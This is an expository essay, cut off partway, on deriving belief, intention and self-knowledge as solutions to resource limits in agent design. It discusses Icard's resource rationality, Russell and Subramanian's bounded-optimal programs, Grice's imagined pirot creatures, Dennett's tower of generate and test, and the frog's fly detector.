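# Deriving belief, intention and metacognition as solutions to resource problems in agent design

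## What it means to derive a mental state from a resource problem

Most philosophers of rationality take it for granted that people have beliefs, desires and intentions, and ask which ones they ought to have. A smaller group of philosophers and cognitive scientists asks why an agent should have such states at all. They answer that thinking uses time, memory and energy, which are limited for any agent with a body, and that a belief or an intention may be a good way of managing with what is available. The method is usually called creature construction, after a series of increasingly capable creatures that the philosopher Paul Grice imagined in the 1970s. Its fullest current statement is the philosopher Thomas Icard's book-length manuscript *Resource Rationality* (2023), in which he suggests that many features of human thought make sense mainly as ways of using limited resources well.

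Good behaviour does not obviously require a particular kind of mind. An animal's survival depends on what it does, so a creature with a fixed stock of responses that did the right thing on every occasion would live as long as one that formed beliefs and weighed them. Anyone who wants to explain belief by its usefulness therefore has to say what forming beliefs adds to behaviour.

Belief, desire and intention are propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition, something that may or may not be true. A shop owner can believe that her shop is open, want it to be open, or intend that it be open by nine. Philosophers sort these attitudes by their direction of fit. Belief has a mind-to-world direction. If the owner believes the shop is open when it is shut, her belief is mistaken and should change. Desire has a world-to-mind direction. Her desire for the shop to be open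 isn't mistaken if the shop is shut, but the shop has to open for her to get what she wants. Intentions resemble desires in this respect, though they also involve a commitment to act.

To derive belief from a resource problem, one has to arrive at an inner state that helps to produce an agent's behaviour, and show why the agent would be worse off without it. By contrast, in 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles obey certain axioms, a theorist can describe the agent as if it assigned probabilities to the ways the world might be and utilities to the outcomes, and always chose the option with the highest average utility. The theorem is about choices and leaves open whether anything inside the agent corresponds to these probabilities and utilities, so it does not derive beliefs or desires in this sense.

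### The task, described from outside

The derivation starts by describing the agent's situation as what decision theorists call a sequential decision problem. For a bird that hides seeds in autumn and lives on them in winter, each state specifies where the seeds are, how hungry the bird is and whether a hawk is in the hedge at a given moment. The actions are what the bird can do, such as dig, hide a seed, fly or wait. Its observations are what it sees and hears, and they can mislead it, since a quiet hedge may still hold a hawk. Probabilities describe how likely each state is to follow a given action and how likely each observation is in a given state. Utilities measure how good it is to take an action in a state.

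The score for a way of behaving is the sum of the utilities over a whole life, averaged over the lives that chance could produce. Some theorists count later utilities for less than earlier ones. The problem is sequential because an action that gives less utility now can lead to more later, as when a farmer plants grain instead of eating it.

The probabilities and utilities are part of the theorist's description of the task, and the agent need not represent them. In a study of evolution the utility might be the number of offspring, and in a laboratory it might be a payoff that the experimenter stipulates. Icard also allows pleasure, preference and objective goodness. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, the computer scientists Russell and Subramanian also place the utility function outside the agent, and are concerned at first with "what it does, not necessarily what it thinks". If the description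 assumed that the agent itself represented probabilities and utilities, deriving belief and desire from it would be circular.

### Strategies and programs

A strategy here is a full specification of what an agent would do after every possible history of observations. If the bird receives one of two observations at each step, there are more than a billion possible histories after thirty steps, and its strategy specifies an action for each. The strategy describes the bird's disposition to behave and doesn't imply that the bird stores a list of these actions.

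A program is a particular way of carrying out a strategy. Suppose two pupils correctly answer every multiplication up to twelve times twelve. One has learnt the table by heart and the other works out each product by repeated addition. They have the same strategy but different programs, the first using memory and the second using time.

Some strategies are impossible for any program to carry out on a given machine. Russell and Subramanian's example is tournament chess on an ordinary computer. A program that searches every line of play to the end and then makes the best move is easy to write, but it runs out of time long before the search finishes. It loses without making a move, so it does not carry out the strategy of always playing the best move. However, a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs, and at least one of them must score best against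 a given population of opponents. Russell and Subramanian call such a program bounded-optimal.

People meet the same wall quite early. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* retells an example of the philosopher Christopher Cherniak's, in which someone with 140 logically independent beliefs tries to check the whole set for consistency. There are about 1.4 × 10⁴² cases to go through, some 20 billion years of work for a very fast supercomputer. (The article describes the cases as pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make only 9,730 pairs. The larger figure is 2¹⁴⁰, the number of ways to mark each belief true or false.)

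An agent's beliefs and intentions, if it has any, are part of its program, but its success at the task depends only on its strategy. If resources were unlimited, two programs that carried out the same strategy would be equally good, and there would be no reason to prefer the one with beliefs. An argument for mental states therefore has to be based on the resources that programs use.

### Value, success and cost

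Icard breaks the tie with a subtraction:

V(π) = U(π) − C(π)

Here π stands for a program. U(π) is its expected success at the task, the averaged sum of utilities just described. C(π) is its expected resource cost, and V(π) is U(π) minus C(π). A program is resource-rational to the extent that its V(π) is high compared with the values of the other programs available to that kind of agent.

Cost in this formula means opportunity cost. Energy and memory matter only because the agent could have used them for something else, and the cost of using them is the good they would have done there. The cost term is redundant when a theorist can list every use to which an agent might put its resources, because the theorist can then simply pick the best combination. But the brain uses the molecule ATP, its main fuel, for nearly everything it does, and every process takes time, so no one can list all the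 alternatives. Theorists therefore measure the quantity consumed, in molecules, seconds or steps of computation, and multiply it by a fixed conversion rate to turn it into utility.

The fixed rate is an idealisation, since the tenth hour of free time is usually worth less than the first. It is tolerable for small amounts, and it also constrains the theorist, who must apply the same rate to every program and so cannot choose a different one for each piece of behaviour that needs explaining.

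Suppose program A achieves success worth 10 and uses resources worth 4, while program B achieves success worth 8 and uses resources worth 1. B is the better program, with a net value of 7 to A's 6, even though A does the task better. If the value of success doubles and the value of the resources stays the same, A nets 16 and B nets 15, so A becomes the better program although neither has changed. They are equal when success is worth one and a half times its original value. If A were the program with the elaborate inner life, the example would show that an elaborate inner life is worth the resources it uses when enough is at stake. Every derivation of a mental capacity depends on a condition of this kind, whether or not its author states it.

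One can also set a budget, exclude every program that exceeds it, and rank the rest by success alone. Icard calls this the "panoramic" approach, and calls subtracting a penalty for each operation the "cost-theoretic" approach. The two can rank programs differently. A budget of 3 excludes program A, so B wins however high the stakes, while a budget of 5 allows both, so A wins however low the stakes. Russell and Subramanian prove two parallel results for a simple machine that runs ready-made decision procedures, which they illustrate with a mail sorter. Under a fixed deadline, the best program is the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. Under a fixed penalty per second, it is the procedure with the highest accuracy after the penalty is subtracted. A budget suits limits that an agent cannot change, such as a deadline. Penalties suit resources like energy, where whatever one task leaves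 over can be used for another.

### Two general measures of cost

A theorist needs measures of resource use that do not depend on hardware to apply the formula to creatures in general, rather than to one brain or computer, and Icard uses two such measures.

One way to measure the resources a strategy needs is to count the states in the smallest finite automaton that can carry it out. A finite automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of internal states. Each state determines an action, and each new observation moves the machine from its present state to the next. The measure is abstract, but it has a physical basis, because a creature has to spend energy to keep many configurations distinct.

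An experiment published by Machado in 1993, and retold by Icard, illustrates how strategies differ in the number of internal states they need. Pigeons pecked a left or a right key, and food came more often the more evenly their pecks covered all the possible sequences of a certain length. For sequences of length one, the best strategy was to alternate, which takes two internal states. For length two, it was to repeat left, left, right, right, which takes four. Pigeons learnt both. For length three, the ideal cycle is eight pecks long, and no pigeon found it. Almost all of them ended up pecking in a way that was statistically indistinguishable from chance, which comes close to covering the sequences evenly and doesn't require the bird to keep track of its place in a cycle.

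The other measure is information: how much an agent's action depends on the state of the world it is in. If P(s, a) is the long-run probability of finding the agent in state s taking action a, and P(s) and P(a) are the probabilities of each taken separately, then the cost is

I(S; A) = Σ P(s, a) · log₂ [P(s, a) / (P(s) · P(a))]

where the sum runs over all pairs of a state and an action. Consider an animal that sees a red or a green light, each half the time, and presses left for red and right for green. Red-and-left has probability 1/2, where chance alone would give 1/4. The ratio is 2, its logarithm is 1, the same holds for green-and-right, and the total is one bit. An animal that pressed left whatever it saw would score zero. One that followed the light three times out of four would score about 0.19 bits, so on this measure a rough sensitivity to the world is cheap and the last degree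 of precision is dear. The reasoning behind the charge is that an agent which responds differently to different states must somehow encode the difference, and finer codes take more resources.

The number of internal states a strategy needs and the information its actions carry about the surroundings do not determine each other. The alternating pigeon and the animal that follows the light both need two internal states, but the pigeon's pecks carry no information about its surroundings, which never change, while the other animal's presses carry one bit. The left-left-right-right pigeon's pecks also carry no information, yet it needs four states. Under further assumptions, however, the information does set a lower limit on the memory a strategy requires. A theorist can also turn one kind of demand into the other by redescribing the problem. If the whole history so far counts as the present state,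 the alternating pigeon is responding to its present state, and its task appears to demand discrimination rather than memory.

Both measures apply to a strategy and give the least that any program for it must use. They can therefore show that doing well in a certain environment takes a lot of inner structure, but not what that structure is like. An automaton with a thousand states might or might not contain something that deserves to be called a belief.

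### From Simon to resource rationality

The idea that a theory of rational choice should account for the resources used in choosing is about seventy years old. In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon argued that part of what theorists call the environment may lie "within the skin" of the organism, so that a poor memory is a condition of the problem just as a hard winter is. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means settling for the first option that is good enough. The statistician I. J. Good later used the term "type II" rationality for maximising expected utility while accounting for the resources used in deliberation.

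Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (1987) took these drawbacks of computation into account in the design of medical software. It divided the value of a computation into what it adds to the doctor's knowledge of the case and the drawbacks for the doctor, such as delay or recommendations that are hard to follow. A rough rule can therefore be worth more than a complete analysis, even to someone who accepts the complete analysis as the ideal. Horvitz did not assume that the drawbacks can simply be subtracted from the benefit, as Icard does in the simplest case, because one may depend on the other.

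Russell and Subramanian (1995) read Good and Simon as seeking the best course of thought for each decision. Finding it may take more effort than the decision justifies, so Russell and Subramanian instead optimised the program, which a designer chooses once for everything the agent will meet. *Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) applied the idea to human psychology. It subtracts the opportunity cost of a mental shortcut from the utility of its result, much as Icard does, and holds that people never have to work out the best shortcut themselves, because evolution, childhood development and learning have already done most of that optimisation. *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources* (Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths, 2026) presents the approach at book length, with tools for applying it.

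Lieder and Griffiths write their formula for a person who already has a state of belief, and look for the best shortcut that person could use. This is a sensible starting point for a psychologist, but it can't explain belief because it assumes it. Icard proposes explaining the architecture itself by asking whether a program that has belief, intention or another mental state does better overall than one that lacks it.

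### Inevitable, or only sensible

Deriving a mental capacity from a resource problem might establish either of two claims. The inevitability claim, which is much stronger, is that almost any suitable process of learning, evolution or optimisation would produce the capacity. The plausibility claim is that the capacity is one good solution to a real resource problem.

Suppose that program B, with its score of 7, works by forming beliefs. That supports the plausibility claim, provided that the score reflects resource demands agents really face and that the beliefs are what keep B's demands low. It gives little support to the inevitability claim, because some program C without beliefs might also score 7, or score 6.9 and be much more likely to evolve. Establishing inevitability would require showing that every program about as good as B also has beliefs, and that the processes that build minds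 tend to reach programs that good. Icard thinks such arguments sometimes succeed when enough of an agent's architecture is already fixed, but for propositional attitudes he is willing to settle for plausibility.

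## Grice's sequence of imagined creatures

Paul Grice was an English philosopher best known for explaining how speakers convey more than their words literally mean. His imagined creatures come from "Method in Philosophical Psychology (From the Banal to the Bizarre)", his presidential address to the Pacific Division of the American Philosophical Association. The division elected him president in 1975 (Strawson and Wiggins, *Paul Grice*, 2001). *The Conception of Value* (1991), a collection of his work on the metaphysics of value, reprints the address. Grice wanted to know what sort of concept belief is, and he turned to imagined creatures because of four puzzles about it, though limited resources are not the address's main subject.

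### Four puzzles about mental terms

Suppose we define belief by behaviour, so that Ann believes it is raining if she is disposed to act as if it is raining. How she would act depends on what she wants. If she wants to stay dry she will take an umbrella, and if she wants to rinse the mud off her boots she will not. The definition therefore has to mention wanting. It also has to mention belief again, since Ann will take the umbrella only if she believes that umbrellas keep off rain. A definition of wanting has the same problem, because it has to mention both belief and wanting. Ann wants to stay dry if she is disposed to do what she believes will keep her dry, provided there is nothing she wants more.

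Grice was also unsure whether psychological principles are true by definition or could have been false. One example is the old saying that whoever wills the end wills the means. If a man believes that revising is the only way to pass an exam and still refuses to revise, we may say that he does not really will to pass, which makes the saying true by definition. But the saying also seems to describe how minds happen to work, in which case it could have been false.

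People also seem to know what they believe and want without watching their own behaviour, and they may be unable to be mistaken about some of these states. Philosophers call this privileged access. It is puzzling if beliefs are things a theory posits to explain behaviour, because people have no such access to other things that theories posit, such as electrons.

The remaining puzzle is which psychological laws belong in an explanation of the concept of belief. Grice imagines an "Optimism Law", which says that the more someone wants something to be true, the more likely they are to believe it. This may well hold for people, but it does not seem to be part of what belief is, so a philosopher who uses laws to explain the concept needs a reason to leave this one out.

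### Concepts fixed by a theory

Grice responds to the circle by treating mental terms as theoretical concepts, which get their content from the laws of a theory that explains behaviour, instead of defining them one at a time. His two basic terms are judging and willing, simplified forms of believing and wanting. The laws connect them with each other, with what a creature perceives and lacks, and with what it does. Judging is whatever has the role these laws give it. The circle is then harmless, as it is in chess, where one explains check by mentioning the king and the king by mentioning check.

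Grice uses a toy theory of pain to separate two ways of introducing a term like this. The theory's only law is that anyone in a certain state hollers. A theorist could claim that there is exactly one such state and name it "pain". It would then be a contingent fact that people in pain holler. Or the theorist could define being in pain as being in some state or other that makes one holler, and then that would be a necessary truth. Grice suggests that we waver over the saying about ends and means because we slide from one procedure to the other.

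He prefers the definition because naming requires a single state to name. Two animals of the same species might develop different bodily systems that serve the same function, and so might one animal at different times of its life. The definition doesn't specify which bodily system a creature uses, but we still learn more from it about the inside of a creature than we do from Savage's theorem, since the laws specify what causes each state and how the states combine to produce an action.

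Grice's laws hold other things being equal. They can say that hungry animals eat the food in front of them, that they do not eat if they see a predator, and that they eat despite the predator if they are starving. When laws conflict, the theorist applies the one with the most specific condition that fits the case. The theorist can therefore extend the psychology of a simple creature to a more complex one by adding laws, without declaring the old ones false. Grice took the idea of such a series of creatures from Aristotle, who held that the kinds of soul build on one another. The series also allows the same concept of expectation to apply to a dog and its owner, although the dog can expect only its dinner and the owner can expect a drought next summer.

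### Toby and the nuts

Grice illustrates the method with Toby, a squirrel-like creature he calls a "squarrel". Toby gobbles the nuts in front of him, and Grice wants to explain why in terms of psychological states. He begins with needs. Squarrels need food because, without it, they eventually lose the ability to do anything squarrels do, including eating. Grice then uses three psychological states to link the nuts to the gobbling.

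- Willing: going without a necessity for a while causes the creature to will it, and taking in enough of it makes the willing stop.
- Prehending, a primitive form of perceiving: when something of a familiar kind stands in a familiar relation to the creature, this normally causes a corresponding state, such as prehending nuts as in front.
- Joining: if the creature has often performed some act on things of that kind, placed in that way, while willing the necessity, and the willing has stopped as a result, it comes to join the necessity, the act, the kind of thing and the relation.

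The law that connects willing, prehending and joining is that a creature will perform an act if it wills a necessity, prehends a thing as placed in a certain way, and joins that necessity with the act on things placed that way. Toby wills food because he has not eaten for some time. He has nuts in front of him, so he prehends them as in front. In the past, gobbling nuts in front of him has ended his willing for food, so he joins food with gobbling nuts in front. He therefore gobbles the nuts. Grice derives judging from joining, so Toby judges gobbling nuts in front of him to be the thing for food.

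In this example, Grice is entitled to posit these states because they simplify the explanation. Suppose a squarrel can come to be short of food in ten ways and can come to notice nuts in ten ways. A theorist who links each pair directly to gobbling needs a hundred generalisations. With the inner states in between, the theorist needs only twenty-one laws: ten leading to willing, ten leading to prehending, and one leading from those states to gobbling. But it does not follow that Toby uses fewer resources by being built this way, which is what a derivation of belief from a resource problem would need to show.

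Toby also has little of what people ordinarily mean by belief. His prehending can be wrong, since its definition doesn't guarantee that there are nuts in front of him, but it comes and goes with what is affecting his senses. His joining persists, but it ties a kind of object to one act and one need, so it wouldn't help a squarrel that wanted to throw nuts at a rival. A belief that there are nuts under the oak would be useful for both eating and throwing them. Grice acknowledges how much he has simplified, and says that a fuller account would need conceptual representation and have to allow for wants that circumstances frustrate.

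### The genitor and the engineer

Grice proposed to work out the laws by designing a series of creatures, which he called pirots after a nonsense word of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's. One writes a psychological theory for each kind of pirot and compares it with the concepts we apply to similar real animals. Where the two do not match, Grice says, one must "go back to the drawing-board". He chose this method partly because he was impressed that we apply richer sets of mental concepts to more complex animals. He also hoped to learn sooner whether he was on the right track than he would by asking what people are prepared to say about beliefs and wants and then tidying up the answers. He did not dismiss that procedure, but it leaves a philosopher with many theories that fit equally well.

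The genitor is the designer, who decides what a pirot should be able to do. An engineer then works out how a body that obeys the laws of physics could do it. Both are fictions, and neither creates anything. The genitor's decisions supply the pirot's psychology, and the engineer's supply its physiology. Since the genitor knows no engineering, he has to refer to actual animals to avoid designing something that nobody could build.

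The genitor's only aim is that his creatures survive. Grice defines a living thing as something with a set of operations that use up its stored energy, and it must perform each of them often enough to remain able to perform any of them. A rabbit, for example, has to eat to be able to run, and run to be able to keep eating. Grice argues that the aim of survival hardly needs a separate assumption. New members of a kind come from existing members, so there is no reason to suppose that a kind exists unless its members tend to last long enough to produce others.

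Pirots differ in how hard it is for them to survive. Some can absorb energy where they stand, and some only have to change posture, as a plant turns to the light. Others have to find food because it is not always abundant. Pirots far along the series can cope with an indefinite variety of surroundings, and Grice thinks these may be the rational ones. The simplest pirots need no psychology. In *Before meaning*, Wharton and Cornell retrace the series with sea sponges and lizards. They describe psychological processes as ways of representing the surroundings for use in survival, and say these processes become more nuanced as organisms become more complex.

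Given his aim, the genitor installs a mental state only if it produces behaviour, since otherwise there would be nothing for it to explain, and only if that behaviour helps the creature to survive. This solves Grice's puzzle about which laws matter, because only laws that the genitor would have a reason to install help to fix a mental concept. The Optimism Law is not one of them, since a squarrel that judged nuts to be present whenever it was hungry would spend the winter trying to eat nuts that were not there.

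That verdict depends on the circumstances more than Grice allows. Animals that tend to give up searching for food too early might do better if hunger made them a little more hopeful than the evidence warranted, which would give the genitor a reason to install a weak Optimism Law. The law would then count, by Grice's test, as part of what belief is for those animals. The test is good at excluding tendencies that are useless everywhere, but it does not reliably separate what is essential to belief from what is useful in one habitat.

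### Richer thoughts

Grice gives a general account of how a creature gets from simple judgings to complicated ones. A theorist can already say that a simple pirot will judge something tomorrow, or that it either judges that its prey is in the tree or judges that its prey is in the bush. The words "will" and "or" belong to the theorist's description. In Grice's first stage, they are built into new kinds of state, so the pirot can now expect something and can "or-judge" that its prey is in the tree or the bush. A pirot shows that it is or-judging by waiting between the two places, watching both, and being ready to pounce as soon as it judges which one the prey is in.

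At the next stage, the "or" becomes part of the content of the thought, and the pirot judges that its prey is in the tree or the bush. This is only a new notation for the same state until the pirot can put one such construction inside another, and think that if the prey is in the tree or the bush, it cannot be in the burrow. Grice would grant this ability only to pirots whose behaviour calls for a fairly high grade of inference, in which premises and conclusion belong to a single thought. If the simpler kind of state is enough to explain what a pirot does, the theorist should attribute only that state to it.

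Grice sets a similar requirement for general categories. A theorist may treat judging and willing as forms of a single state, accepting, only if accepting has explanatory laws of its own. Grice offers one such law, which replaces separate laws for judging and willing. Other things being equal, a creature that accepts "A or B" and rejects A will accept B. So a creature that judges that its prey is in the tree or the bush, and then judges that it is not in the tree, will judge that it is in the bush. Likewise, a creature that is set on having nuts or berries, and then decides against nuts, will be set on berries.

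Grice justifies these steps partly by their usefulness to the pirot and partly by economy for the theorist. He does not mention that they also reduce the number of separate provisions the pirot needs. A pirot that can judge ten simple things has 1,013 possible or-judgings that combine two or more of them. If each were a separate kind of state, the pirot would need a separate provision for each. If it can put "or" between thoughts it already has, it needs only the ten thoughts and a way of combining them.

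### Judging about one's own judgings

The step that later writers on metacognition find most suggestive has three stages. Grice starts with pirots that can judge and will things about the world but not about anyone's judgings or willings. He notes that it would help a pirot to anticipate others' actions, which it could do by judging what they will. The genitor therefore builds pirots that have thoughts about other pirots' minds, and only then builds pirots that have thoughts about their own.

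Grice derives these pirots' ability to regulate themselves from a law they already obey. Other things being equal, if a pirot wills something to be so and judges that it is not so, the pirot makes it so if it can. The genitor lets this law apply to the pirot's own states. If a pirot wills that it should not will to eat the seed corn, and judges that it does will this, the pirot stops willing to eat the corn if it can, and the engineer has to make sure that it sometimes can.

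A pirot that learned what it wills by watching its own behaviour would often learn too late, because that behaviour may be what it is trying to prevent. For example, it might discover its craving for the seed corn only after eating some. The genitor therefore installs the law that a pirot which judges or wills something also judges that it does so. On Grice's account, creatures have this privileged access because self-control would be of little use without it.

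He also installs the converse law: if a pirot judges that it wills something, it does will it. Otherwise it would waste effort suppressing willings it did not have. Both laws hold only when other things are equal. In self-deception, a creature may will something and judge that it does not, or judge that it wills something when it does not.

Grice also tries to account for the idea that people cannot be wrong about their own beliefs. Let J²p mean that a pirot judges that it judges that p, and let J³p add one more layer. He supposes that no behavior of a creature without language could distinguish J³p from J²p. To leave room for later pirots that can talk about such states, he adopts a law that a pirot has J³p exactly when it has J²p. He then defines believing that p, in a strict sense, as J²p. Believing that one believes that p is J⁴p, which is equivalent to J²p by two applications of the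 law. A pirot therefore believes that it believes something exactly when it believes it.

Grice gives much less support for this last step than for the others. Self-control gives the genitor a reason to install privileged access, but Grice gives no survival advantage for making beliefs incorrigible. He relies on the absence of any difference in behaviour, but two programs can behave identically while differing inside. The law does have one merit that Grice does not claim. If a pirot that judges something must also judge that it does so, it must also judge that it judges that it does so, and so on without end. A finite creature could not hold all of these as separate states, so it needs some way of collapsing the layers.

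Grice then uses higher-order states to address the circularity he began with. We can say that a man wills to entertain his brother whenever his brother comes to town without adding "if he believes that his brother has come", because he will be disappointed to learn that his brother came and went without his knowing. We would have to add the condition if he were only disposed to entertain him. Grice uses this difference to define a sophisticated kind of judging. Suppose a creature wants some end and must choose between acts that will achieve it only if p is true and acts that will achieve it only if p is false. It judges in this sense that p if it wills that, in any such situation, it should will an act of the first sort. The definition mentions willing but not believing, so it avoids the earlier circularity. Because it applies only to creatures that can will things about their own willing,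 Grice keeps the simpler kind of judging for animals and for people's unconscious judgements.

### The missing price list

Resources matter throughout Grice's story, but he almost never quantifies them. His creatures run on stored energy, he wants to avoid wasted effort, and he gives each pirot only the operations its way of life requires. Yet the genitor chooses designs by survival alone, and the engineer tells him only whether a design can be built. This is closest to Icard's panoramic approach, except that Grice never specifies the resource budget. Lieder and Griffiths later made such constraints an explicit part of the model, and Icard puts them "front and center".

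The argument for privileged access changes if we count the resources that self-knowledge uses. Suppose that one willing in a hundred is worth suppressing, and that suppressing it gains the pirot 5 units of success. If the pirot registers every willing, it benefits only if each registration reduces its success by less than 0.05 units. At 0.01 units each, registering a hundred willings loses the pirot 1 unit and gains it 5, but at 0.1 it loses 10, and would do better with no self-knowledge at all. It might do better still if it registered only the willings that were likely to cause trouble. Grice's law covers every willing and every judging, but his argument from self-control does not require anything so general. Later work on metareasoning treats how much a creature should attend to its own thinking as an optimisation problem.

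### Can everyday psychology justify itself?

Towards the end of the address, Grice replies to an opponent who wants to abolish mental concepts. The opponent argues that Grice values these concepts for explaining behaviour, and that future physiology will explain it better. The opponent concludes that, by Occam's razor, we should then stop saying that anyone believes or wants anything.

Grice answers that the two theories explain different things. Physiology may explain the movements of a man with a club, but whether he is walking towards you or coming at you depends on more than how his legs move. Grice adds that predicting one another is not people's only reason for ascribing mental states. In his fable, a neurophysiologist tells his wife that he will no longer need to understand her thoughts and feelings, since his instruments will find a cause in her cortex for every movement she makes.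 He then invites her to dinner and asks whether she would mind if he brought the apparatus, and Grice suspects that she might decline.

Grice concludes that everyday psychology "contains the materials needed to justify its own entrenchment", while no rival contains a basis for justifying anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* explains this by distinguishing how people think from how they ought to think. Everyday psychology may be inaccurate about how people think and still specify how they ought to, so we could not replace it with a more accurate science without loss.

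A system's ability to justify itself is only a weak reason to accept it. A code of honour can give its followers honourable reasons for keeping to it even if it is ruining them. The case for everyday psychology depends on the further claim that no rival allows for justification. If that is true, a critic who argues that we should give up everyday psychology is relying on it, because to argue is to offer reasons to someone who can believe and decide.

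This is a good reply to someone who wants to abolish all talk of reasons and thinkers, but a much weaker one to someone who wants to revise everyday psychology. A critic could do without outright belief and desire, keep credences and goals, and still hold that some conclusions are better supported than others. Grice would have to show that the revised theory is either everyday psychology under other names or unable to justify anything, and he does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that only "some preferred part" of everyday psychology may have this special status.

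Grice offers a different kind of support by imagining "very intelligent rational pirots", who can put themselves in the genitor's position and ask how they would design themselves to survive. If the genitor has done his work properly, they will arrive at the design they already have. They can also ask why they should go on surviving, and Grice hopes they could answer by endorsing standards for choosing their ends, which need not concern only themselves. Their approval would still come from minds of the kind under examination. But evidence that creatures with beliefs survive better than creatures without them does not depend on anyone's approval, and it could persuade a critic who doubts that belief is worth having.

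### Models and other ladders

Grice called the genitor's programme primarily a heuristic device, and it is not obvious what a story about invented animals can establish about real ones. Sarkia (2021) compares the method to scientific modelling. A Gricean modeller picks out the primitive building blocks of intentional agency and builds up from them to behaviour typical of agents. Sarkia contrasts this with analogical and theoretical modelling. Analogical modelling takes one exemplary kind of agent as the model for other kinds, as when someone treats a company as if it were a person. Theoretical modelling reasons from a general framework of laws, without detailed reference to building blocks or examples.

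On this reading, Toby is like the foxes and rabbits in a textbook model of predators and prey. The model contains only births, deaths and feeding, and its populations rise and fall in cycles, so those ingredients are enough to produce cycles. An ecologist would have to study a particular forest to show that they cause the cycles there. Similarly, Grice's sequence can show that willing, prehending and joining would be enough to produce some piece of behaviour, which fits the plausibility claim better than the inevitability claim. The philosopher Elijah Millgram, who uses creature construction to investigate the self, takes a more practical view of such arguments and treats metaphysics as a design and engineering science.

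Others have built similar sequences, including Bratman, whose creatures become planners. The best known is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "Tower of Generate and Test". *Towers and Trees* (Godfrey-Smith, 2025) traces it through Dennett's books of 1995 and 1996. Darwinian creatures adapt only by mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives, and Popperian creatures can try out an act in their heads and discard it if it looks bad. Gregorian creatures use social tools, especially language. Toby would be a Skinnerian creature, because he associates gobbling with food only after gobbling has worked, and nothing in his design lets him consider gobbling beforehand.

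The tower makes the savings easier to see than Grice's sequence does. All the creatures on it depend on producing variants and testing them, but a Darwinian creature with a bad variant may die of it, a Skinnerian creature may only be burned, and a Popperian creature loses only the time and energy it spends thinking. This explains why it is better to be higher up the tower, but not how any lineage got there. The philosopher Hayley Clatterbuck raised this problem, observing that it is not obvious how adjusting existing traits could produce what look like real discontinuities between closely related species. In reply, Dennett (2019) admitted having "skimped" on how evolution could have made the transitions from Skinnerian to Popperian to Gregorian creatures, and sketched an explanation. Grice's genitor does not face this difficulty because he can design each creature from scratch, whereas evolution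 can only modify existing animals.

The philosopher John Pollock's sequence, in *The Phylogeny of Rationality* (1993), starts with a more advanced agent than Grice's. Pollock's agent already has beliefs that reflect its surroundings and likes or dislikes its situation, and when it dislikes the situation it tries to change it. Pollock counts a system of cognition as good if it will probably bring about situations the agent likes, whereas Grice measures success by survival. Pollock then argues that much of the structure of rationality provides the only apparent solutions to "logical and feasibility problems" that come up in designing such an agent. Unlike Grice, Pollock makes feasibility an explicit part of the argument. But because Pollock's agent starts with beliefs and likings, the argument can explain only what else an agent needs. A solution may also be the only apparent one because nobody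 has yet thought of another.

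## From fixed responses to internal representation

To explain belief itself, we have to start further back than Pollock does, with an agent that represents nothing. The simplest such agent uses a lookup table that pairs every possible history of observations with an act. Whenever it has to act, it looks up its own history and performs the act listed there. A table can encode any strategy, so with the right table this agent would do as well at its task as any agent could, but the table would be impractically large.

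### Two million entries or two states

Suppose the agent observes either a one or a zero at each step. After 20 steps there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories, and a table covering steps 1 to 20 has 2,097,150 entries. Each further step roughly doubles the size of the table. A table for 300 steps would have more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Now suppose the agent should press a lever if it has seen an odd number of ones so far, and wait otherwise. A finite automaton with two internal states can do this. It starts in the first state, where it waits. A one moves it to the second state, where it presses the lever, and the next one moves it back. A zero leaves its state unchanged. The automaton and the table carry out the same strategy, but the automaton needs only two states and four transition rules, and it works just as well after 20,000 steps.

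The saving is possible because the task has a pattern. There are at most 128 ways to wire up a two-state machine of this kind, but 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways to assign one of two acts to each history of length 20. If a coin toss determined the right act for each history, no program could be much shorter than the table. Small machines are useful to real creatures because the right act usually depends on only a few facts about the past.

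Where there is such a pattern, an agent with limited memory does better with internal states than with a table. But we cannot tell whether a machine's states represent anything by counting them. Suppose each input is a click of a button that switches a heater in the next room on or off, and that the heater was off at the start. The machine is then in its lever-pressing state whenever the heater is on, so we might reasonably say that this state represents the heater being on. Now suppose instead that each input is a coin landing heads, and that an experimenter rewards presses after an odd number of heads. The machine is the same, but its state now corresponds to nothing outside it except the record of past tosses.

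Philosophers usually require more of a representation. In the demanding sense that Icard describes, a representation needs a vehicle, a physical state or structure that one can identify from one occasion to the next. The vehicle must have a reasonably stable meaning, and the agent's behaviour must exploit the relation between the vehicle and what it stands for. Without such requirements, any successful behaviour would show that the agent had an internal model of its surroundings, and the claim that agents have such models would be uninteresting.

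### The frog's fly detector

A standard example of a simple representation comes from *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959). They recorded from fibres in frogs' optic nerves while using magnets to move objects across the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the eye. They found four main kinds of fibre. One responds to sharp edges, one to moving edges and one to dimming. The fourth responds to small, dark objects with a curved outline that move into the part of the scene the fibre covers.

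Fibres of this fourth kind did not respond when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the eye. They responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph, but not when the researchers fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together. Lighting made little difference to their response. The researchers were tempted to call these fibres "bug perceivers".

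The vehicle here is the activity of the fibre, and its meaning is something like "fly". Philosophers still argue about whether it means a fly, food or any small dark thing that moves. A frog will jump at almost any small moving object and will starve when surrounded by food that doesn't move. The example also assumes that the fibres make the frog strike. The recordings show what excites the fibres, but they do not test this assumption because the researchers kept the frogs still.

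Even if they do, the signal is very different from a belief. The fibre keeps responding to a fly that stops in view, but a tenth of a second of darkness permanently ends the response. The signal also both indicates a fly and prompts a strike, whereas in people these two functions are split between belief and desire.

### Less machinery and less data

A frog could have a separate nerve pathway from every pattern of light to the right movement. A fly in one place might appear against any of 100 backgrounds, in any of 20 levels of light and at any of 5 speeds, so the frog would need 10,000 pathways for that place alone. With a detector for a fly in that place, it would need only one signal for all 10,000 patterns.

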